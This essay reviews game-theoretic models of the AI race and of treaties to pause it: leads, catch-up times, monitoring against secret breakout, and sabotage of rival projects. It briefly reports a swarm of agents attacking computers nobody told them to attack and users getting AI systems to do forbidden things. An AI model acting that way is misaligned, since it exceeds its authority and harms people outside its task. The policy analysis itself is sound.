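The original Montreal Protocol required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In 1990, governments agreed to end this use by 2000, and two years later they moved the date to 1996. The existing limits stayed in force while governments negotiated new ones, as Harstad recommends. But in his model, countries start with very strict limits and relax them, whereas the Montreal parties started with moderate limits and tightened them.

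Whether an investment makes its owner more willing to accept limits depends on whether it pays off with or without them. Suppose two companies each spend 3 on a factory. The first company's factory makes a substitute for an existing product and earns 4 only if governments restrict that product. The second company's factory makes the existing product and earns 4 only if they don't. The first company will support a restriction even if the restriction imposes other costs of up to 4 on it. The second will oppose the restriction unless someone pays it at least 4. The 3 that each company has already spent doesn't affect its position because it can't get that money back.

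A party that has invested in complying with a future treaty may want a deal so much that it accepts poor terms. Clean investment can therefore make a treaty more likely while weakening the investor's bargaining position. DuPont had an advantage over a country that has built a wind farm, because it could hope to sell its CFC substitutes to everyone else who had to comply.

### Rules that reward past use

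Regulators often divide a limit according to past use, partly because existing users would otherwise resist the limit. In many fisheries, each boat's quota depends on its past catch. Suppose ten boats each catch 100 tonnes a year, and a regulator is about to limit the total to 800. Each boat will get 80 tonnes. If one boat doubles its catch in the year used to set quotas, it gets 145 tonnes and the others get 73 each. If all ten double their catches, each gets 80 again, but fewer fish are left.

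The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol, shows how valuable early expansion can be. It limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but contribute to global warming. For China and most other developing countries, the starting level is their average HFC level for 2020 to 2022 plus a fixed allowance for an older group of chemicals. Negotiators chose those years in advance, so countries had time to expand.

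| Period | Limit as a share of the starting level |
|---|---|
| 2024–28 | 100% |
| 2029–34 | 90% |
| 2035–39 | 70% |
| 2040–44 | 50% |
| From 2045 | 20% |

A country that used one extra tonne in each of the three counting years gained the right to use 16.4 extra tonnes by the end of 2044. China also divided its national production quota among manufacturers according to their output in those years, and many of them accepted very low prices to increase their share. But demand for air conditioning was growing too, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra production was an attempt to win quota.

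Regulators can avoid this problem by basing rules on what happened in years that have already passed, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with its cut-off date for nuclear tests. The American acid rain law of 1990 gave power plants sulphur dioxide permits based on the fuel they had burned from 1985 to 1987. It also applied the same emission rate to all plants in its first phase, so those that had burned dirtier coal got no extra permits.

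Countries can still bargain over a baseline set in the past. The original Montreal Protocol measured cuts from 1986 levels, but at the Soviet Union's request it allowed countries to count some factories that were still under construction. Companies also have reason to expand as soon as they think a limit might be coming if regulators always base limits on past use.

### Growing too big to ban

Some companies expand to influence whether a rule exists at all. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title term for businesses that make changing the law a significant part of their plan. Such a company might start in a legal grey area or break the law, grow quickly and then ask its customers to defend it.

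The main example in Barry and Pollman's 2016 manuscript is Uber, which connects passengers with drivers through an app. Most large American cities already restricted taxis, often by limiting the number of licences. Barry and Pollman describe how Uber ignored an order to stop operating in San Francisco and kept expanding. At times it cut fares so far that it was effectively paying people to ride, which gave it more customers who would object to a ban.

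Virginia also ordered Uber to stop operating. Uber sent its customers the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them emailed him. The company also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told officials not to interfere with Uber's drivers. When Illinois legislators passed a bill that Uber opposed, 25,000 people signed the company's petition in the first hour, and the governor later vetoed the bill.

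In 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of Uber's fleet in New York. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and he dropped the plan. The city stopped issuing most new for-hire vehicle licences in 2018, but by then the number of these vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000. Existing vehicles kept their licences, so Uber and its rivals were able to keep the much larger fleet they had built up over those three years.

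Regulators also have a commitment problem. Suppose an unlicensed service does harm that a city values at 5. On the same scale, officials would lose support worth 1 by shutting it down when it has a thousand users, and 8 when it has half a million. They would like to promise at the outset to shut it down however large it gets, but the company knows they will change their minds, so it can avoid a shutdown by growing faster than they can act.

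Companies that move first make it harder for others to wait for permission. In a 2013 policy paper, Uber said it had held back from offering rides with unlicensed drivers because of the legal risk, while competitors went ahead and regulators did little to stop them. It then announced that it would offer them too. A company's promise to hold back, such as an AI company's safety pledge, comes under similar pressure when rivals gain customers by moving first.

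A popular service, unlike a stockpile of weapons, may be worth having. Taxi rules often protected existing licence holders by keeping taxis scarce, and Uber's customers gained from having more rides available. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that lawbreaking like Uber's can create opportunities for democratic feedback. But a company that can email every customer has an advantage over people harmed by traffic or low pay, who may not be organised. Collier, Dubal and Carter's *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* finds that the politics of Uber doesn't fit the usual models of regulation. It describes a pattern in which a newcomer disregards the old rules and then gets separate ones, while drivers and customers have little independent power.

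Famous companies are a biased sample, since those that regulators stopped early had no chance to become famous. Even so, Barry and Pollman mention some well-known failures. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which sent television broadcasts over the internet, both went bankrupt after losing in court to copyright owners, who could sue without worrying about losing votes.

Uber retreated in France when the authorities targeted its executives as well as its drivers. It had continued to run its UberPop service despite a law against it and had paid its drivers' fines. In June 2015, French police detained two Uber executives, and the company suspended the service within days.

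San Francisco acted earlier with electric scooters. Bird, Lime and Spin put scooters on its streets in March 2018 without permission. The city made them remove the scooters in June, and in August it gave its only two permits to Scoot and Skip, which had waited for approval. Bird, Lime and Spin had only a few months to win customers, so rejecting them was much easier than taking Uber away from people who had used it for years.

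## Formal models of the AI race and of agreements to slow it

A race to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, differs from a race to build warships in two ways. A party that rushes may lose control of what it builds and harm everyone, including itself. Discoveries also spread, so the party behind (the follower) advances partly by using the work of the party ahead (the leader). The first formal models of this race were about how a lead affects safety, and more recent ones are about how it affects the chance of an agreement.

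### How a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. Precautions range from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster.

If every team knows how capable the others are, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and each team values a rival's success half as much as its own. The leader can then take precautions of 0.6, which give it a 60 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. To win, the second team would have to cut its own precautions to 0.3, leaving a 30 per cent chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options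 have an expected value of 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by cutting its precautions to win. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader's precautions fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 80 per cent.

Knowing more about capabilities makes this race more dangerous, because teams that find out they are close cut their precautions to win. Suppose two teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and capability varies twice as much as precautions can. The paper's formulas then put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

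Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find a more mixed result, in which states compete less when they learn they are far apart but drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly decides who wins. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, even the smallest lead decides the race, so the two results may be compatible. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. A government that exaggerates its progress to improve its bargaining position could therefore make the race more dangerous.

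A lead also affects what the follower does. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a follower that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. They do not find this restraint when the follower is capable and the two are bitter rivals.

### Sharing technology to end a race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper by two of the same researchers, adds an agreement in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered civil nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

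In the model, two states do research. Each discovery brings benefits, but research can cause accidents that harm both. The first state to pass an unknown threshold gains "transformative AI" and a lasting advantage, while the other suffers a lasting loss. Under the agreement, the follower stops its research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands the follower an older one. The gap between them stays the same, and either can return to racing if the other cheats.

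In one example with high stakes, the agreement works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the follower has too good a chance of winning to give up. If the leader is three or more ahead, it expects to win anyway and prefers not to share. A leader that spent another year extending its lead before the talks could therefore lose interest in an agreement just as the follower became eager to sign.

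Lower stakes do not necessarily make a deal more likely. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's loss from 4 to 1 in the same example, the two sides reach no deal whatever the gap between them, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. In other cases a very large lead does end the race. A distant follower may give up without a deal if early discoveries bring little benefit, or the leader may keep sharing to avoid the accidents that the follower would cause.

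Stafford and Trager also explain why sharing technology can persuade a follower to stop research when cash would not. If the leader paid the follower to stop, the gap would grow until the follower could no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader would stop paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the money. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race. The payments in Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control likewise last only as long as the threat behind them.

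The follower might take the technology and continue its research in secret. In some versions of the model, this risk prevents a deal. In others, the deal holds even without monitoring, because transformative AI is so far off, or accidents so damaging, that secret research isn't worth the expense. In practice, the leader would also need to find discoveries that are valuable to the follower but do little to help it build the technology it has given up.

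### How long a follower takes to catch up

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, published a more ambitious proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited facilities.

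Gan, an economist, asks how long each country would have to respond if the other secretly resumed development. The answer depends partly on how the follower makes progress. It does its own research and also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion slows as the gap between them closes, because the follower has less left to learn.

Suppose the leader is six units ahead and the follower advances one unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader stops and the follower keeps up that speed, it will draw level in six months. But once it has closed half the gap, diffusion adds only 0.4 a month, and near the end the follower has little besides its own research. It takes about 12 months to catch up, twice as long as the lead suggests. In general, the catch-up time is

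ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, both measured when the leader stops.

Gan calculated diffusion from figures proposed by the AI Futures Project rather than measuring it. The figures were a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months. Assuming constant research speed, they imply that the follower gets 94 per cent of its progress from diffusion if the lead is four months, 80 per cent if it is six months and 58 per cent if it is eight. If followers learn less from leaders than this, they will catch up sooner after a halt.

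A lead of this kind lets the leader pause alone. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race at full speed. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader stops for 12 months and works on safety, and to 27 per cent if both countries do so. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the chance to 7 per cent. But these figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends as soon as one country finishes developing its AI. If the other country goes on to finish its own, the chance of a catastrophe after the same 24-month pause is 79 per cent.

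Slowing down can be worse than stopping. Gan tests a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk, which slows the leader most when its systems are most capable. The rule makes the leader's programme safer, but the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage, and the overall chance of catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 per cent.

### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan studies the agreement itself by assigning each country a payoff for each outcome. Survival is worth 1 and full control over the future another 4. If both countries pause or both race, each expects half the control.

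| Outcome for a country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries advance and end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5.

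Monitoring can change this if it reveals a breakout while the other country still has time to restart. The cheating country then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, so complying is at least as good as cheating if the chance of timely detection is 32 per cent or more.

Each country also has to be willing to pay for the monitoring. Pausing together gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than racing does, so neither will accept monitoring that costs it more than that. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs each country about 10.3 divided by the number of months in the response window. With a 12-month window, it costs 0.86, which leaves each country with a payoff of 1.64, compared with 1 from racing. With a 6.9-month window, it costs about 1.5, and the countries are no better off than if they raced.

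Deterrence at this level of spending still leaves a lot of risk, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent the whole gain of 1.5 on monitoring at the start of the pause, a breakout would still succeed about half the time. A government that worries about an irrational or badly informed rival might therefore refuse an agreement that satisfies Gan's condition.

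### Why the time to respond shrinks

During the pause, neither country trains better systems, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles research capacity every year. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause therefore has four times the research capacity of one that starts at the beginning, and closes the same gap faster.

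| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of monitoring per country | Payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so the agreement loses support between months 18 and 24. Gan puts the date at month 18.9. Unlike the balance of power in Powell's account of preventive war, the capability gap that inspectors can see stays constant, and only the speed of a possible breakout changes.

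How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, Gan finds that the agreement can last until month 31.8. By then so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries won't sign. The duration also depends on how quickly the leader can restart its programme. If restarting takes one month, the agreement lasts until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9.

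Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Under Gan's equations, even an agreement with monitoring at half the cost would lose support after about three years, when the follower could catch up in less than three and a half months. Negotiators could respond by restricting new chips as well as training. The model doesn't show how much this would help, because Gan treats the growth of computing power as given. However, doubling the growth rate moves the date when an agreement loses support from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

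A commitment to safety research could also extend the agreement. If the follower promises to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can check that it does, the pause becomes safer, and so more valuable to both countries, without speeding up a breakout. In the example, the agreement then lasts until month 25.5.

All these dates assume that the leader would restart if it discovered a breakout. With the payoffs in the table it would, since a race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But the table's payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, half the figure in Gan's simulation. At 80 per cent, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat credible. At the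 higher starting risk, the agreement can therefore hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Closer rivals and slower followers

A follower that relies on its own research catches up sooner, because its progress doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Gan varies how alike the two countries are while keeping the payoffs and the cost of monitoring the same.

| Rivals | Response window at the start (months) | Agreement can last until |
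|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of its progress from diffusion | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| Six months behind, no diffusion | 6.0 | Never starts |
| Six months behind, no diffusion, as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | Never starts |
| Equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.0 | Month 12.4 |
| Equal, and a six-month lead would be decisive | 6.0 | Never starts |

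When two countries are evenly matched, one that cheats takes the lead immediately, so the response window depends on how large a lead the cheater needs before the other can no longer recover. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of about three and a half months would be enough, and an agreement would be possible in every case in the table, at least at the start.

The leader could also try to slow the follower down. If diffusion were half as fast, for instance because AI companies protected their research better, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would raise the figure to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity would raise it to 13.3. Gan uses the last two changes as simple stand-ins for hardware restrictions, such as export controls on chips.

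These are modest gains for large interventions, and Gan doesn't account for the interventions' cost or feasibility. The model also leaves out the follower's reaction, which might be to build its own chip industry, steal more research or refuse to negotiate with a country trying to hold it back. If restrictions pushed the follower to rely more on its own research, they could eventually shorten the response window they were meant to lengthen.

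### What Gan's dates depend on

The exact dates deserve little weight. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and states that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Gan took the speed of AI development, the chance of catastrophe, the size of the lead and the catch-up time from judgements that the AI Futures Project made for its own scenarios. When Gan repeated the main calculation with AI development taking twice as long, the date moved only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. But Gan kept the catch-up time at 12 months in that check, and the result depends much more on that figure.

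Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader, but in the simulation it usually doesn't. If the leader pauses for the full 36 months and the follower secretly advances past it, the leader restarts with more computing power and still finishes first, at month 39.6. The agreement game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

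Even when an agreement is possible, the countries may not reach it, because if each expects the other to race, racing remains the best choice for both. Gan's model counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. The model may also understate compliance because it covers a single round of decisions, and countries that expected to renew the agreement many times might have more reason to comply.

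The model leaves out the period before the pause, which is its most important omission for anyone thinking of building a lead before negotiating. The leader starts six months ahead without having given up anything to get there, and the follower has done nothing to prevent it.

### Whether the leader would sign

In *Part III* of a report series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model the decision to join an agreement. These guarantees are proposed security devices on AI chips that could prove what a chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. In the model, an agreement is worth 1 to each side, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. A side that wins the race gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival.

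In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A side that has already signed will cheat only if doing so gives it more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep the chance well below that. They also warn that chips that enforce rules directly could make cheating more rewarding than chips that only report violations would. A country that found a way around the rules could race ahead while its rivals' chips still held them back.

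The same calculation applies to a leader deciding whether to sign. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. Aarne and Petrie write that such a leader might still join under plausible assumptions, but the prize would have to be smaller, or its fear of catastrophe greater, than in their main example. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, racing is worth 0.96 and the leader signs. If winning is worth 2 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.44 and the leader stays out.

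The follower could then offer concessions, and has good reason to, because a race is worth only 0.27 to it in the main example. If the two sides can divide the total value of an agreement, 2, however they like, both prefer a deal to a race as long as the leader gets between 1.08 and 1.73. If they split the gain over racing equally, the leader gets about 1.4, compared with 1 if the two had been evenly matched. This is the simplest form of the argument for building strength first, and it requires that the follower can't go back on the concession later.

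Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model assumes defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Most governments would probably prefer defeat to catastrophe. That makes racing more attractive than these figures imply, and the leader would demand more in return for signing an agreement.

In Gan's model, a stronger leader gains more from an agreement, which seems to be the opposite result. If the leader expects a race to give it 60 per cent of the control instead of half, its gain from pausing rises from 1.5 to 1.62, while the follower's falls to 1.38. The follower then has more reason to cheat, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.9.

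The difference comes from the terms of the agreements. Gan's pause freezes the leader's advantage, so the leader is happy to sign and the follower is harder to satisfy. Aarne and Petrie start from an equal agreement, which requires a strong leader to give up its advantage. A larger lead therefore makes an equal deal less attractive to the leader and a freeze less attractive to the follower. Technology sharing and other side payments can narrow the difference, but in Stafford and Trager's example even sharing fails once the lead is too large.

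A lead still gives the leader time. Against a follower that learns nothing from the leader but has as much computing power, Gan calculates that the leader must be at least 11.6 months ahead for an agreement to start at the original cost of monitoring. The required lead falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half as much computing power as the leader, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter. Gan notes that a wider lead might also increase the leader's expected share of control, and the two effects would then work against each other, but the model doesn't connect them.

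These models also all start too late to show how the lead arises. A follower that expects the leader to demand a freeze has reason to buy chips and speed up its research before the talks, which would reduce the response time that the lead was supposed to provide.

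## Whether the lessons of arms control apply to AI

Writers on AI policy disagree about whether a country should seek a lead in AI, and those in favour want it for different purposes. A lead might make a rival accept a deal, give the leader time to work on safety, or keep a rival from getting dangerous AI first.

### What a lead could buy

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made an influential early case for a US lead in AI. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and rapidly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He believed this would give its owner overwhelming military power. He thought an early treaty would be unstable because a country that broke it could win within months. He therefore wanted the United States to get so far ahead that China knew it could not win, and only then offer a deal.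 China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

China would then depend on a promise from a country strong enough to break it without consequences, which is a commitment problem. Aschenbrenner hoped the offer would prevent a last Chinese attempt at sabotage, but China would have good reason to attack before the offer came, while it still could.

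Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to have a large enough lead to use a few months of it for safety work at the most dangerous stage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, now puts this purpose first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted democracies to gain a clear advantage and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. He thinks even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

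Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. If American companies are six months ahead, they can spend six extra months on safety before a rival that keeps its pace catches up.

Amodei therefore wants to enlarge the American lead. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Amodei asks Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

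Amodei also wants talks with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compares it to the SALT limits on missiles and places it at the very edge of what is possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, combines coordination with China with "holding the line on export controls". The United States would therefore not offer to relax the controls in exchange for an agreement, and China would be negotiating while the United States worked to widen the gap between them.

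China's first reactions to the essay were hostile. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* described the essay as a Cold War playbook, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). These reactions are weak evidence about what China would accept in private, since its government would probably have criticised export controls anyway.

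The lead may also last longer during a slowdown than Amodei's rule implies, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They train on the output of American models, copy proven methods and sometimes use stolen secrets. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less new material to learn from. Gan's model of a pause relies on the same effect.

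In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A country with more computing power can run more AI systems, which matters more as those systems do more of the research. Parrack concludes that the US has enough of an advantage to slow down, but considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate.

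In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project objects that the lead is far too short, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

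Lifland's plan puts restraint before the talks. A pause is a more convincing signal than a speech because the United States gives up part of its lead. But China could use the time to catch up and might get better terms by delaying. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to do that.

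### Whether racing invites an attack

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If China's leaders believe this too, they have reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman add that a rushed project could lose control of its AI, and that a successful one could concentrate enough power to endanger democracy at home.

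They also reject the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a joint pause is worth 3 to each country, winning the race is worth 5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing while the other country pauses is worth 4, so each country would break the pause. If the chance is 50 per cent, racing alone is worth 2.5, and each country prefers to pause as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Above a threshold of 40 per cent, neither country wants to cheat on a partner that is complying, so inspections need only reassure each that the other is doing so. A government that thinks the risk is 5 per cent will still want to race.

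*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance in AI rather than wait until they trust each other. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect the sabotage to begin with spying and cyberattacks and to escalate, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and want governments to make it more stable, for instance by putting data centres far from cities.

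If a rival can destroy a build-up before it matters, the build-up wins few concessions. But the rival has to notice the project in time and do lasting damage. The strikes on Iran destroyed enrichment plants and left inspectors unable to account for the uranium. A copy of an AI model would be much easier to hide than uranium. A rival that had to guess how far a project had progressed might also attack one that was years from success, as in Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden weapons programmes.

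Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, think a preventive war over AI is unlikely (2025). A government would have to believe that its rival was about to gain an enormous and lasting advantage, that an attack would prevent this, and that war with a nuclear power was less dangerous than letting the rival get ahead. Few leaders are likely to be confident of all three while experts still dispute AI's effects.

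Fearon doubts that the advantage could be so large. His essay is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. According to the editors' summary, he argues that even a country with a large lead in AI could not count on destroying a well-prepared nuclear arsenal or blocking retaliation. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or deliver warheads in other ways. He worries more about AI helping small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

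His argument also weakens the case for building strength first. Suppose nuclear war would cost each side 0.9 in the bargaining model, where the prize is worth 1. Both sides then prefer any division to war, whether A's chance of winning is 50 or 90 per cent. China would have less reason to attack a rising United States, but also less reason to make concessions to it.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible. He lists three ways to avoid an attack: protect or hide the AI project, threaten retaliation, and reassure the rival. Each has a drawback. Hiding a project makes the rival more suspicious, and threatening retaliation does little to deter sabotage that nobody can trace.

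Two other contributors disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger is greatest during the long period when neither side knows how far the other has got, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that companies already neglect safety under competitive pressure. That pressure may also discourage the openness that Kreps's argument depends on.

### Reassuring a rival

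A country leading the AI race might avoid an attack by proving that it would not use its power to destroy its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could do this, and calls the use of AI to threaten another country's survival "trampling".

American promises not to misuse a decisive advantage can more easily prevent a preventive war if China is unsure that the United States will gain one. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States used such an advantage to trample it, and 20 if it fought a preventive war that was sure to work. It attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 20 per cent. If China is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, American promises have to bring the perceived chance of misuse below 20 per cent. If China sees only a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent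 chance that the United States would be the one to get it, it sees a 25 per cent chance of an American advantage. The promises then only have to bring the perceived chance of misuse below 80 per cent.

Aschenbrenner's plan would remove this uncertainty, since he wants China to know before talks begin that it has lost. It would be hardest to reassure China at that point.

Patell and Guest give two reasons for this difficulty. A penalty that matters to the United States today may be trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. Its leaders may also change, or want more once they are able to get it, so their present intentions are a poor guide to how they will act later.

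Spending money to show good intentions therefore tells a rival very little. Suppose the United States would lose 20 in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would gain 100 from trampling China while a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would pay up to 20 for a signal that prevented war, but the aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would both avoid the war and be able to trample China. This holds whether they pay at once or in instalments.

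A public pledge works better in principle, because a government is penalized only if it breaks its word. But the penalty would have to exceed 100. American voters might not punish a profitable betrayal of a rival, and other countries might no longer be able to. The United States could instead place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke the pledge. That penalty wouldn't depend on voters or foreign governments, but the assets would have to be very valuable and safe from seizure by an extremely powerful state.

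The strongest option in theory is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the ability to trample. The United States could build AI systems that lack certain dangerous skills or refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Companies could start by writing that principle into the documents that set out how their systems should behave. But users still get AI systems to do things their developers have forbidden. China would need to check every powerful system it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. Even a harmless-looking system might do research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction.

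Patell and Guest think several weak measures together might still reassure a rival unsure about the threat. Several researchers, including Michael Mazarr of RAND, discussed related ideas in shorter papers in 2026.

A more direct way to reassure rivals is not to build the threatening system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Governments would check compliance largely by tracking AI chips. According to the proposal, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer, but these drawbacks are smaller than the danger of a race.

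Those costs fall mainly on the leader, which helps explain why a country that expects to win would refuse to sign. Whether the leader signs depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, as in Aarne and Petrie's model.

### A cartel instead of a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" of their earlier study, because military and civilian AI often work the same way and both are spread throughout the economy.

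A chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues proposes making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. Leading states and companies would form a cartel and enforce common standards, such as separate hardware, particular safety procedures or watermarks that outsiders could verify. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems, help with compliance costs and exclude non-members from valuable markets.

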